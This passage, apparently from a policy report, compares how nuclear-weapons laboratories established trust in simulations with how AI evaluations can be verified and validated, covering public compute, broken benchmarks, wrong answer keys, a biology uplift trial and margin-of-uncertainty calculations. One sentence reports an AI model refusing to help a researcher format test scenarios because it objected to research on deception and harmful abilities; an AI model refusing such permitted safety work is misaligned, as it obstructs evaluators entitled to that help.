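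Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, and Dawn, a smaller machine in Cambridge, form the first phase of Britain's AI Research Resource, which cost £300 million. The government has committed another £1 billion to increase the country's public compute twenty-fold over five years. UK AISI advertises "priority access" to more than £1.5 billion of compute in this and a related supercomputing program, but doesn't say what share of machine time it gets.

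Other safety researchers have to compete for computing time. The government's 2025 call for proposals covered fundamental AI research, national security, biology and materials. A later call, reposted in Startup Networks' *Funding opportunity AIRR compute opportunity AI open access*, offered 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU hours per project, mainly for science. Start-ups backed by a £500 million government fund can get up to 1 million GPU hours, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*.

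Isambard-AI can provide about 48 million GPU hours a year. The 200 GPUs needed to retrain a very large model would use 1.75 million of those hours if they were busy all year, or less than 4 percent. Reserving that share for evaluation would take little computing time from other researchers.

The United States has no single equivalent. A federal task force proposed a National AI Research Resource in 2023, at an estimated cost of $2.6 billion over six years. The National Science Foundation started a much smaller pilot in January 2024, which gives American researchers and teachers time on federal machines and credits from companies including Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The pilot's first call for research proposals focused on safe and trustworthy AI, so safety projects had an unusually strong case for receiving these resources.

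President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to use AI for science. It brings together companies, universities, the Energy Department's laboratories and 15 federal agencies, according to the White House site *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*. NIST joined in August 2026 through its centers for AI in manufacturing and critical infrastructure (NIST 2026). Safety testing would have to compete with scientific projects for the mission's computers unless the Energy Department set time aside for it.

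The Energy Department is getting some of its new machines through partnerships with chip companies. In October 2025 it announced Equinox and Solstice at Argonne, with Nvidia and Oracle, and Lux and Discovery at Oak Ridge, with AMD. The AMD partnership is worth about $1 billion. A department official said the companies would provide the capital and the machines, the laboratory would host them, and both sides would share the computing power. This makes public money go further, but the government controls only part of the machines' capacity.

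Europe's largest public supercomputer is JUPITER, at the Jülich research center in Germany. It cost €500 million, including six years of operation, and the European Union paid half. The EU also supports "AI factories" (19 by October 2025), which offer supercomputer time and technical help to researchers and companies, especially start-ups. An evaluator could apply for time, but the program's main purpose is to help Europeans build and use AI.

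All of these machines are small beside the largest private ones, as the number of AI chips shows.

| Computer | AI chips | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI (Britain) | 5,444 | Opened in 2025 |
| Equinox (United States) | 10,000 | Announced in 2025 |
| JUPITER (Germany) | About 24,000 | Opened in 2025 |
| Solstice (United States) | 100,000 | Announced in 2025 |
| Colossus (xAI, private) | About 200,000 | Size in mid-2025 |

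The chips come from different generations, so chip counts are only a rough guide to computing power. Private clusters have also kept growing. For its second site, xAI planned a first batch of 550,000 newer chips, about 100 times as many as Isambard-AI has.

### State ownership and its alternatives

A state that owns frontier-scale compute can decide who uses it and for what, as the weapons laboratories could with their computers. Its evaluators can test open-weight models without revealing their methods to a company, and no supplier can cut them off mid-investigation. They can also keep dangerous experiments inside a secure building. To study how abilities emerge during the training of the largest models, a government would need a machine big enough to train them or a developer willing to share one.

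Evaluation alone is a weak reason for a government to build a large supercomputer. The most capable models are closed, and owning 100,000 GPUs doesn't give a government the right to run them. Chips age quickly, and a public machine would probably still depend on Nvidia or AMD for the next generation. The work also comes in bursts, when companies release models. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU hour, renting 200 GPUs costs about $1 million for ten weeks and $5.3 million for a year, so an evaluator that needs them for only ten weeks has little reason to pay for the full year.

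Free credits from a developer or cloud company are the cheapest alternative, but the donor can end them or attach conditions. UK AISI's fund for outside research, the Alignment Project, offers computing power as well as money, according to an article by Elizabeth Greenberg. My Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme* lists Amazon Web Services among the fund's backers. Amazon is also a major investor in Anthropic, whose models the institute tests. Support from such a donor is tolerable for general research, but an evaluator should pay for the computing power it uses in tests that inform its verdicts.

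A cloud contract gives the evaluator a right to the service and the option of moving to another supplier. But the largest suppliers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, have all invested in leading AI developers, and Google also builds frontier models. For open-weight models, the evaluator can limit its dependence on any one supplier by making sure its software can run on more than one cloud.

Evaluators can often test a closed model before release only by using compute that the developer supplies. This lets them see the model as customers will, but it also makes them more dependent on the developer than other sources of compute would. In one comparison, Souly and colleagues had to replace the unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.5 with the released one because of availability problems. On another occasion, Sonnet 4.5 refused to help one of them format descriptions of test scenarios, objecting to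 research on deception and harmful abilities. An open-weight model on a public machine could do such tasks, and the evaluator could retrain it if it refused.

A sensible arrangement would combine a budget for tokens, cloud contracts for running open-weight models, a few percent of an existing public machine and a small secure cluster for classified work. Governments may have other reasons to build much larger computers, such as scientific research or industrial policy.

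## Establishing that a simulation can be trusted

Faster computers let the weapons laboratories run more detailed simulations, but the directors who signed the yearly letters also needed reasons to believe the results. In *Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation* (2007), Sandia researchers Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano recall hearing two bad reasons. Some people thought a simulation with more detailed physics must predict better, and others trusted whatever a particularly good scientist produced. The researchers argue that neither reason is enough when the consequences of failure would be severe, and that confidence has to rest on several kinds of formal checking.

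Verification means checking that a program solves its equations correctly, and validation means checking that the answers match the real world closely enough for the intended use. To judge a weapon from the results, the laboratories compared its margin, meaning how far it was from failing, with their uncertainty about that margin.

### Verification: checking the mathematics

The equations that describe how heat and materials move rarely have exact solutions, so a program has to approximate them. It divides the object into a mesh of small cells and keeps one average value of each quantity, such as temperature, for each cell. Smaller cells give smaller errors. In a second-order method, the error should shrink with the square of the cell width, so halving the width should cut the error to a quarter.

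A tester can check this on a problem with a known answer. The table gives invented results for two programs that are both supposed to use a second-order method. It also gives the relative amount of computing each mesh needs in three dimensions.

| Cell width | Error, correct program | Error, faulty program | Computing needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 16 |
| 1/4 | 0.005 | 0.02 | 256 |

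The correct program's error falls by a factor of 4, or 2², at each step, and the exponent shows that the method is second-order. The faulty program's error only halves, which makes it first-order. Its answers still approach the right value, and a single run would look plausible, but the slow improvement shows that there is a mistake, perhaps in how the program treats the edges of the mesh. The tester must know what theory predicts for the problem, because many second-order methods drop to first order near a shock wave even when the programming is correct.

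Few realistic problems have known answers, so testers often invent an answer. They choose a formula for the solution, work out which extra terms would make it satisfy the equations exactly, and run the program on the altered problem. The problem need not make physical sense, since the test concerns only the mathematics.

A real weapons simulation has no known answer to check against, but comparing results from different meshes still gives an estimate of the error. Suppose three meshes give results of 1.080, 1.020 and 1.005. The gaps between them are 0.060 and 0.015, a ratio of 4, which again indicates a second-order method. If the finest mesh has an error of *e*, the one before it has an error of 4*e*. The gap of 0.015 is therefore 3*e*, so *e* is 0.005 and the exact answer should be close to 1.000. This calculation, known as Richardson extrapolation, works only if the cells are already small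 enough for the errors to shrink at a steady rate.

Such checks take a lot of computing. Halving the cell width in three dimensions creates eight times as many cells, and the program must also take twice as many time steps, so each halving needs 16 times as much computing. Peery (2003), in *Big engineering in the field of scientific computing*, put Q, then the newest machine at Los Alamos, at about 10,000 times the speed of a Cray Y-MP. That is enough for three halvings (16³ = 4,096) but not for a fourth.

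The computing power needed to refine a mesh helps explain a serious gap that outside reviewers found. In 2006, Congress asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to examine the laboratories' methods. The resulting report, *Evaluation of Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties Methodology* (2009), says in its chapter *Use of the QMU Methodology* that even the most advanced supercomputers lacked the memory and speed to refine the mesh far enough with the best physics models, and that in practice the laboratories did not estimate the errors that remained. Scientists who don't know the size of these errors may blame the physics for them and waste years correcting a model that was right.

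People also make mistakes in setting up a simulation. Oberkampf and colleagues point out that one analysis may involve dozens of design files, hundreds of materials and thousands of welds or fasteners, and that even careful experts can enter some of this information incorrectly. Their highest standard therefore requires independent analysts to reproduce the important simulations.

### Validation: checking against experiments

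A program can pass every mathematical test and still solve the wrong equations. Only experiments can reveal this, and the Sandia researchers arrange them in a hierarchy. Experiments at the lowest level test single effects, such as how one metal responds to a shock. Those at the middle levels test components and subsystems, which combine several effects, and those at the top test the complete system in realistic conditions. The simpler experiments are easier to control and measure but less like the real system.

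Sandia can still test many complete systems because the parts it designs are not nuclear explosives. *The US Is Building a New Truck for Nukes* (Lee, 2026) describes a crash test in which rockets drove a truck designed to carry nuclear weapons, loaded with mock weapons, down a track and into a barrier. Jason Berger, who led the test, said his team would use the data to build a simulation tool for analyzing many other crashes. This was the second and last full-scale crash in the program, so engineers will have to rely on simulation for most other speeds and angles.

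Los Alamos and Livermore lost the top level of their hierarchy, full nuclear tests, in 1992. They could still fire projectiles at samples of material, use powerful lasers to create extreme conditions, and carry out "subcritical" experiments, which use nuclear material but stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. These experiments can show which of several competing physics models is best, but the National Academies' chapter *Overview* notes that they cover only a very limited part of the conditions in a nuclear explosion. The experiments also have to be ready when the programmers need them. Oberkampf and colleagues list poor coordination between simulation and experiment among the most common and damaging problems in the computing program.

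### The archive of past tests

For complete nuclear explosions, the laboratories have only the archive of past tests. National Academies (2009), a follow-up letter by the same committee, examined this archive. Much of it consists of film, chemical samples, written records and traces from oscilloscopes, instruments that draw an electrical signal as a line. The scientists simulate the explosion, calculate how the sensors, cables and oscilloscope would have responded, and compare the resulting line with the one on the film, instead of simply accepting the old interpretation of the trace.

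This re-analysis has uncovered mistakes in the recorded data, in earlier analyses and in the simulations. It also showed that Los Alamos and Livermore differed systematically in how they inferred a weapon's yield from chemical traces. The committee praised the re-analysis as careful and found younger scientists enthusiastic about it, which matters because most of the people who ran the tests have retired.

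The archive had gaps. Some designers' notebooks were missing, and some data were still in individual scientists' safes. The records of early tests were less complete, although those tests were more likely to include the failures and anomalies that help show a weapon's limits. When staff found an error, they added a correction to the original file, but they had no formal system for alerting everyone who had already used the faulty data. The committee also saw no systematic plan for keeping backups at a distant site, which was surprising because nobody could collect the data again.

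Even a perfect archive of past tests would leave many questions unanswered, because the laboratories rarely tested weapons close to the point of failure, and their instruments mostly recorded overall results, such as the yield, with few details of what happened inside the weapon.

### The danger of tuning

Programmers fitted correction factors, which they called knobs, to old nuclear tests. These knobs had no physical meaning. According to Peery, the resulting programs were useful for interpolation, or predicting what happens between conditions the laboratories had already tested. Nobody could say how reliable the programs were beyond those conditions.

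A straight line, for example, has two adjustable numbers, its slope and height, which can be set so that it passes exactly through any two points. Its agreement with those points is therefore no evidence that the true relationship is a straight line. A third point that nobody used to draw the line would test whether it is.

Despite ASCI's work on better physics, the National Academies committee found that the laboratories still used four adjustable parameters, or "knobs," which it collectively called the largest gap in the scientific understanding of a nuclear explosion. To estimate the overall error in their physics models, users set the knobs to fit a chosen set of data, then compared the simulation with measurements that often came from the same archive of nuclear tests. Good agreement may therefore result more from the tuning than from accurate physics.

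Oberkampf and colleagues suggest two protections. One is to tune a model only on experiments that isolate single effects, then see whether it predicts the behavior of a larger system. If two models match the data equally well, the one that needed tuning only on the single-effect experiments deserves more confidence. The other is blind prediction, in which modelers commit to an answer before seeing the measurement. At the highest standard, most predictions for complex systems should be blind. Blind prediction is practical for new laboratory experiments but hard for old nuclear tests, because the laboratories have had the results on file for decades.

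A successful prediction does not show how accurate the next one will be. The National Academies committee saw no clear way to measure how closely a new problem resembles past experiments, and concluded that the comparison takes much expert judgment.

### Quantification of margins and uncertainties

In 2001, the laboratories began to develop a common framework for combining simulations, experiments, test data and judgment. They called it quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU), and by 2006 NNSA had endorsed it as its principal method for assessing weapons, according to GAO.

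QMU is designed for systems that can fail abruptly. *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)* (Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues, 2005) explains this with a gasoline engine. The fuel releases almost the same energy with any spark strong enough to ignite it, but does not burn at all if the spark is slightly too weak. Engineers call this sudden drop in performance a cliff, and they call the step that the engine has to complete a gate. A nuclear explosion has to pass through a series of gates.

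For each gate, the margin *M* is the distance between the expected performance and the threshold for success. The uncertainty *U* covers possible errors in both. The laboratories want the ratio *M/U* to be well above 1.

Suppose a cable has to hold 100 tonnes and engineers estimate that it can hold 130. The margin (*M*) is 30 tonnes. The engineers could be wrong by 5 tonnes about the strength of the steel, by 4 about the effect of wear and by 3 about the load. These add up to an uncertainty (*U*) of 12 tonnes, so *M/U* is 30 ÷ 12 = 2.5.

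Adding the three figures assumes that all the errors occur together in the harmful direction. If they are independent, they will often partly cancel, and engineers usually take the square root of the sum of their squares. That gives √(25 + 16 + 9), or about 7.1, and raises the ratio to 4.2 without any change to the cable. Other conventions lower it:

| How the engineers calculate the ratio | *M* | *U* | *M/U* |
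|---|---|---|---|
| Add the uncertainties | 30 | 12 | 2.5 |
| Take the root of the sum of squares | 30 | 7.1 | 4.2 |
| Add them, after doubling each one to be more cautious | 30 | 24 | 1.25 |
| Add them, and also subtract *U* from the margin | 18 | 12 | 1.5 |

In 2007, Los Alamos stated uncertainty as two standard deviations and Livermore as one, according to the National Academies' chapter *Comparison and Contrast of the Use of QMU*. A standard deviation measures how widely values spread. Eardley and colleagues subtract *U* when they define the margin, and note that others do not.

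These choices can greatly change the apparent risk. Suppose the figures of 5, 4 and 3 tonnes are standard deviations and the errors follow a bell curve. The cable then has about a 1 in 160 chance of breaking if the errors always rise and fall together, but only about 1 in 90,000 if they are independent. Both figures would be wrong if very large errors were more common than the bell curve implies, and the weapons laboratories have too few nuclear tests to know whether they are.

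A single ratio also doesn't show which kind of uncertainty is involved. The National Academies committee imagined two types of device, each with a 90 percent chance of working. The first type varies in manufacture, so 10 percent of the devices fail. Devices of the second type are practically identical, but there is a 10 percent chance that scientists have misjudged a property of the material, in which case every device will fail. Using two devices raises the chance that at least one works to 99 percent for the first type, but leaves it at 90 percent for the second. An official deciding how many weapons to keep would need to know which case applied.

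### Sandia's maturity model

QMU summarizes what the laboratories think about a weapon, but it does not show how carefully they produced the simulations behind the numbers. The Predictive Capability Maturity Model that Oberkampf and colleagues developed at Sandia addresses this. It scores six elements of a simulation project from 0 to 3. The lowest and highest levels look like this:

| Element | Level 0 | Level 3 |
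|---|---|---|
| Representation and geometry | Little or no detail of the system | Every part as built, including gaps and fasteners |
| Physics and material models | Formulas that only fit past data, or have an unknown basis | Models based on physics, with minimal tuning |
| Code verification | Minimal software testing | Rigorous tests of all important methods against known answers |
| Solution verification | Large or unknown numerical errors | Small errors in all important results, and independent reruns |
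| Model validation | Few or no comparisons with experiments | Comparisons for all important results in relevant conditions |
| Uncertainty and sensitivity | No analysis of uncertainty | Comprehensive analysis without significant assumptions |

Level 0 relies on personal judgment, which may be adequate for an early study of a design. Level 3 is meant for decisions that rest mainly on simulation, such as certifying a weapon, and requires independent reviewers for every element. The requirements for level 2 are less clear, because the report's summary calls for some external review, but under its detailed descriptions internal review is enough.

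In the Sandia researchers' example, a project scores 1, 2, 1, 0, 1 and 0 on the six elements, in the order of the table. Its managers need 2, 2, 1, 2, 2 and 3, so it falls short on four. The zero for solution verification also limits the scores for validation and uncertainty analysis. Each may be at most two levels above the score for the weaker kind of verification, because a comparison with an experiment means little if the numerical error is unknown. The researchers advise against averaging the scores, which they liken to judging a chain by the average strength of its links. If managers insist on a summary, they should also see the lowest and highest scores.

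The model measures how thorough the work was, so a high score does not certify that the simulation is accurate. If a team begins to study how differences in weld strength affect its results, its score for uncertainty may rise from 0 to 1 even though its predictions are no more accurate. The decision maker still benefits, because the team can now say how much the welds matter. A high score also does not certify that the weapon works, since an excellent simulation might show that it is unsafe.

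The scores depend on honest assessors. The Sandia researchers want people with detailed knowledge of the project to fill in the table, and warn them not to record a status that would "look good" in a program review. In *Development of a fourth generation predictive capability maturity model*, Hills, Witkowski and colleagues call a later version an "expert elicitation tool", meaning a structured way to collect experts' judgments. The scores are still judgments, but the table makes them easier to question.

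### What outside reviewers found

In 2004, NNSA asked JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government, to review quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU). In their 2005 report, Eardley and colleagues called it "highly promising" but unfinished. For most of the possible failures the laboratories had studied, the ratio of margin to uncertainty was between 2 and 10. Using QMU, a laboratory found that one component had an unsatisfactory ratio and planned a design change that would greatly improve it but slightly worsen another part of the weapon.

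But JASON also found that people at the laboratories and NNSA did not agree on what QMU was. Managers saw it mainly as a way to set priorities and explain decisions. Scientists disagreed about whether statistics was fundamental to it. Some senior designers worried that their younger colleagues were relying on simulations instead of learning from the old tests, and some younger designers feared an endless search for precise answers to badly framed questions. JASON urged the laboratories to identify every possible failure, apply the same method to all weapons and publish an authoritative definition of QMU within the year.

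The National Academies committee finished its main report three years later. It called QMU a "sound and valuable framework" and encouraged the laboratories to use it more widely. However, the laboratories' list of gates was still incomplete, as were many of their estimates of margins and uncertainties, and they had not yet properly documented their methods. The committee also warned that applying QMU mechanically could hide a danger. For example, a change that increased a weapon's yield margin might make an accidental explosion more likely.

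Both reviews support QMU as a way to organize evidence and decide what to investigate next, but they give less support to the idea that a ratio can prove a weapon reliable. The reviews were not completely independent, since five of the committee's 17 members had worked on the JASON study.

### Whether simulation replaced testing

ASCI's supporters claimed more for simulation than the National Academies committee did. Dona Crawford, who led computing at Livermore, wrote in the foreword to Larzelere's history that simulation had become "a peer to theory and experiment". The committee called comparison with experiments the "only connection between a simulation and reality". A simulation can show what follows from a theory in far more detail than anyone could work out by hand, but it cannot show that the theory is wrong.

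The laboratories' better argument is that the old tests were too few to establish reliability statistically. Showing with 95 percent confidence that at least 99 percent of one type of weapon would work would require exploding 299 of them without a failure (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05). The United States has carried out only about four times that many tests, spread over many designs and purposes. JASON concluded that the record was too thin for confident statistics and would remain so even if testing resumed. Even before 1992, therefore, confidence in the weapons depended partly on judgment and calculation.

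After testing stopped, according to JASON, some people believed that no amount of science could replace it and that the tests would have to resume. Others thought it would be enough to rebuild each weapon exactly to its original design, but that view lost support because the factories could no longer do so. The case for testing is mainly that scientists might have missed something. Unlike a list of known failure modes, test data can expose a problem that nobody thought to include in the simulation. The National Academies committee listed important but unrecognized phenomena among the possible sources of error.

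JASON thought that this fear should not block other ways of assessing weapons, because designers already understood nearly everything about them in general terms. As a rough check on the experts, its members estimated from informal conversations at the laboratories that about 24 of nearly 1,200 tests, or 2 percent, had confounded the people who planned them. The rate may be lower for current weapons, because the laboratories have studied them more closely and some of the old tests deliberately explored the unknown. JASON had not gone through the records, and recommended that an outside historian do so and publish the figure.

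Doubts also came from people who wanted to avoid testing. In 2007, NNSA argued that repeated repairs would move the weapons further from the designs that had passed nuclear tests. It proposed a replacement warhead with larger margins, which the laboratories were supposed to certify without a test. Congress refused to fund the warhead for 2008 and instead provided $15 million to address "significant systemic gaps" in how NNSA certified weapons.

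On this evidence, simulation replaced testing as the basis for the yearly decision, but not as an independent check on that decision. A new test could reveal a serious error in one design, but not how reliable the whole stockpile is. It would also have political drawbacks that a simulation does not.

Those costs became a current issue in October 2025, when President Trump told the Department of War, the renamed Defense Department, to "start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis" with other countries. Some people took this to mean nuclear explosions and others took it to mean tests of the missiles that carry the warheads. Later statements by the vice president and the secretary of defense did not settle the matter. In *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, Lewis and Stein (2025) point out that the Energy Department is responsible for testing the weapons and constantly does so without nuclear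 explosions.

In *Experts* (Losey, 2025), the experts agreed that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up in nuclear knowledge. This is a strong argument against testing for a country that already has a large archive and decades of work on simulations. But it concerns the consequences of testing, and does not resolve the technical doubts about the simulations.

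In September 2026, the NNSA set off a chemical explosion underground in Nevada to improve U.S. detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). The explosion imitated a "decoupled" test, in which a large underground space muffles the shock. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) links the experiment to allegations that China is secretly testing this way. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports that by early October the administration was also pressing China to agree to reciprocal visits to nuclear sites. Both efforts could help the United States find out what China is doing, but neither can show whether the laboratories' own simulations are right.

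## Establishing that an AI evaluation can be trusted

An official who reads that an AI model scored 32 percent on a hacking test needs the same kinds of assurance as a laboratory director who reads the results of a weapons simulation. For an AI test, verification means checking that the model can solve the tasks as written, that the official answers are right and that the marking is fair. Validation means checking that the score predicts what happens when people use the model. The evaluator then has to compare the score's distance from a capability threshold with the possible error in the score. Official guidance on this is new. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced draft guidance for public comment in early 2026 and acknowledged that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge".

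### Broken tasks, wrong answers and leaks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that evaluators give to many models to compare their scores. One of the best known, SWE-bench Verified, consists of 500 real problems from open-source software. Small checking programs test each attempted fix. OpenAI assembled the benchmark in 2024, after three experts had independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes a later review of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently. Some of the checking programs rejected correct fixes. Test material had also leaked into the data that developers use to train models. OpenAI retired the benchmark in February 2026, 18 months after releasing it, according to Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026).

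OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that too. In eight months, the pass rate of the leading models on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken. Five software engineers also reviewed each of the 286 tasks, and their reviews identified 249 as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

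The faults distort scores in both directions. Some checks were too strict and rejected good solutions that differed in detail from the original programmer's, and some instructions were misleading or left out a requirement. These faults lower a model's score. Other checks were so weak that an incomplete solution could pass, which can raise the score.

The published figures suggest that the score was too high on many tasks. A model with a pass rate of 80.3 percent passed 587 tasks. The engineers counted only 482 sound tasks, so at least 105 of the tasks it passed must have been broken. The engineers named weak checks as the most common fault in 9.4 percent of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, which is probably too few to explain all 105. On the others, the model may have met an unstated requirement by working it out from the surrounding code or because it had seen the solution in training.

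Overly strict checks are easy to miss because the original solution passes them. An evaluator can find them by writing several different correct solutions and a few that are almost right, then seeing whether the checks accept the correct ones and reject the others. Weapons scientists did much the same when they ran a program on a problem with a known answer.

Wrong answer keys are a simpler fault. MMLU is a widely used multiple-choice test of general knowledge. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder gave 5,406 MMLU questions to twelve models from three companies. Of 69 disputed questions, 63 had a wrong official answer. These errors would take 1.2 points from a model that answered every question correctly. That hardly matters when comparing a strong model with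 a weak one, but it can reverse the ranking of two models that both score above 95 percent.

Errors can be far more common in very difficult tests, where few people can check the answers. FrontierMath contains several hundred mathematics problems, some at research level. In May 2026, Epoch AI, the research organization that runs the benchmark, announced on its official page, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed that most of the flags were right and promised corrected scores after people had checked the flags. If the errors made a third of the problems impossible, a perfect model would score 67 percent and appear to have much room to improve. Epoch AI has since begun an initiative to audit benchmarks, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

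Evaluators often use another AI model as a judge to mark open-ended answers, and its mistakes are harder to trace than errors in an answer key. On one set of mathematics problems, changing the judge changed the ranking of the models being tested, and the judges disagreed more as the problems got harder. Comparing the judge's marks with those of human experts, on a sample that includes hard questions, would show how far to trust it.

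Evaluators usually guard against leaks by keeping the tasks secret. NIST began a program in July 2026 that tests models on data their developers cannot see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Outside researchers can contribute data and get a comparison of leading models in return. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models, now bases 60 percent of its main index on private tasks or answers. But secrecy also stops outsiders from finding errors. FrontierMath's problems were unpublished, which may be one reason so many errors survived.

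Ganhotra proposes that every published leaderboard should come with an audit trail. The trail would include the results of any audit, the hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaks, and a second score on the cleaner tasks. An evaluator could publish most of this without revealing the tasks. The second score would be especially useful because it shows how much the known faults affect the result.

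A sound test can still mislead if the evaluator runs it only once. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly in single attempts, but their average fell to 85.8 percent when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and close variants of the same prompt. An evaluator has to decide which figure is relevant to the question. A safeguard, for example, has to work every time, because an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success.

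### Whether a score predicts real use

By 2025, leading models outperformed experts on some written tests of planning and troubleshooting biology experiments. Officials wanted to know whether these models would help a beginner do the work, which an uplift trial tests most directly. Most public trials had tested only written plans, and the few laboratory trials had at most ten participants or covered only short tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger laboratory trial.

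The study had 153 participants, recruited around Boston. Most were undergraduates, and they had almost no laboratory experience. Between June and August 2025, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions. Of the participants, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Each participant worked alone on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus they used was harmless. Nobody told them how to do the tasks or which materials to choose. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

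The researchers had registered their main measure in advance: how many people completed the three central tasks.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption before the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and practiced forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Actual result for the three central tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Actual result for growing cells, one of the three | 68.8% | 55.3% |

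Hong and colleagues found no significant difference on the main measure, but this is weak evidence that the models did not help. So few people finished that the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it 2.6-fold. The trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard formula, it would have needed about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as it had, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 percent.

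Other results suggest a modest benefit. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks, and more of its members reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Across all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered.

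The gap between results on the written tests and in the laboratory has several possible causes. Beginners may not know what to ask or may fail to notice a wrong answer, and the models often recommended the wrong materials for one of the tasks. Forty percent of the group with AI never showed the models a picture of their work. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have closed the gap. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, perhaps because a demonstration conveys tacit laboratory knowledge better than text does.

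*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) borrows a framework from other fields that separates four kinds of validity. Internal validity concerns whether AI access caused the difference between the groups. The biology trial did best on this because it assigned people to the groups at random. It did worst on statistical validity because so few people finished. Construct validity concerns whether the tasks represent the danger. They did so only in part, since nobody had to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into a single project. External validity concerns whether the results apply to other people and other models. A skilled biologist might achieve more with the same models, and a beginner might achieve more with better ones.

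The main problem with using the result now is that newer models are available. OpenAI released GPT-5 on the 28th day of the trial, so the models available to participants changed even during the study. The paper appeared six months after the last session, and developers have released several generations of models since. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The trial will be useful for longer as a baseline, because another team could repeat it with current models and compare the results.

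The United States has no settled official guidance for such trials yet. NIST is taking comments until February 22, 2027, on SP 2400-801, the draft on evaluating uplift that CAISSI released in November 2026. A useful final version would require evaluators to run a larger pilot before setting the size of a trial. The biology researchers ran a pilot and consulted experts, but both led them to expect far more people to finish than did.

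Trials of this size will be rare, so evaluators also need cheaper tests that come closer to real use. FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark in the Artificial Analysis index, grades a model's code changes by whether the software's maintainers would accept them. This is a better guide to usefulness than whether the code passes a set of checks, but it does not show how the changes would work over the following year.

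### Working out the margin

An evaluator could use QMU, the weapons laboratories' method of comparing margin with uncertainty. In a hypothetical example, a developer has agreed to add protections if a model can complete 50 percent of a certain class of hacking tasks. The evaluator tests the model on 200 of these tasks, and it completes 64, or 32 percent, so the margin below the threshold is 18 percentage points.

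If the 200 tasks are a random sample of the whole class, the sampling error at the usual 95 percent level is:

1.96 × √(0.32 × 0.68 ÷ 200) = 0.065, or 6.5 points

The evaluator also suspects that its elicitation was weak and that better elicitation might add as many as 10 points. The root of the sum of squares is √(6.5² + 10²), or 11.9 points, which gives a ratio of 18 ÷ 11.9 = 1.5. Adding 6.5 and 10 directly gives 16.5 points and a ratio of 1.1.

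Adding the two errors is safer here than taking the root of the sum of their squares, which makes sense only for independent errors that are as likely to be too high as too low. Sampling error is like that, but weak elicitation can only make a model look less able than it is. If the shortfall is 10 points, the best estimate of the model's ability is 42 percent, and sampling error could still raise it to 48.5. The root of the sum of squares puts the upper limit at 43.9, which is too low in that case. An evaluator who knows the direction of an error should either correct for it or add it in full.

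A ratio of 1.1 leaves little room for mistakes in the assumptions. McFadyen and colleagues found that larger token limits raised scores on Humanity's Last Exam by 11.9 points on average. Allowing for an increase of that size brings the ratio below 1. Broken tasks could affect the result much more. If 60 of the 200 tasks were impossible, about the share of broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, the model completed 64 of the 140 possible tasks, or 45.7 percent.

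| Assumption | Margin | Sampling error | Elicitation allowance | Ratio, errors added | Ratio, root of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 18.0 | 6.5 | 10.0 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Larger elicitation allowance | 18.0 | 6.5 | 11.9 | 0.98 | 1.3 |
| 60 impossible tasks | 4.3 | 8.3 | 10.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

In the last case, faulty tasks alone shift the score by almost 14 points, twice the sampling error that evaluators usually report. Checking the tasks would therefore be a better use of the evaluator's time than running more of them.

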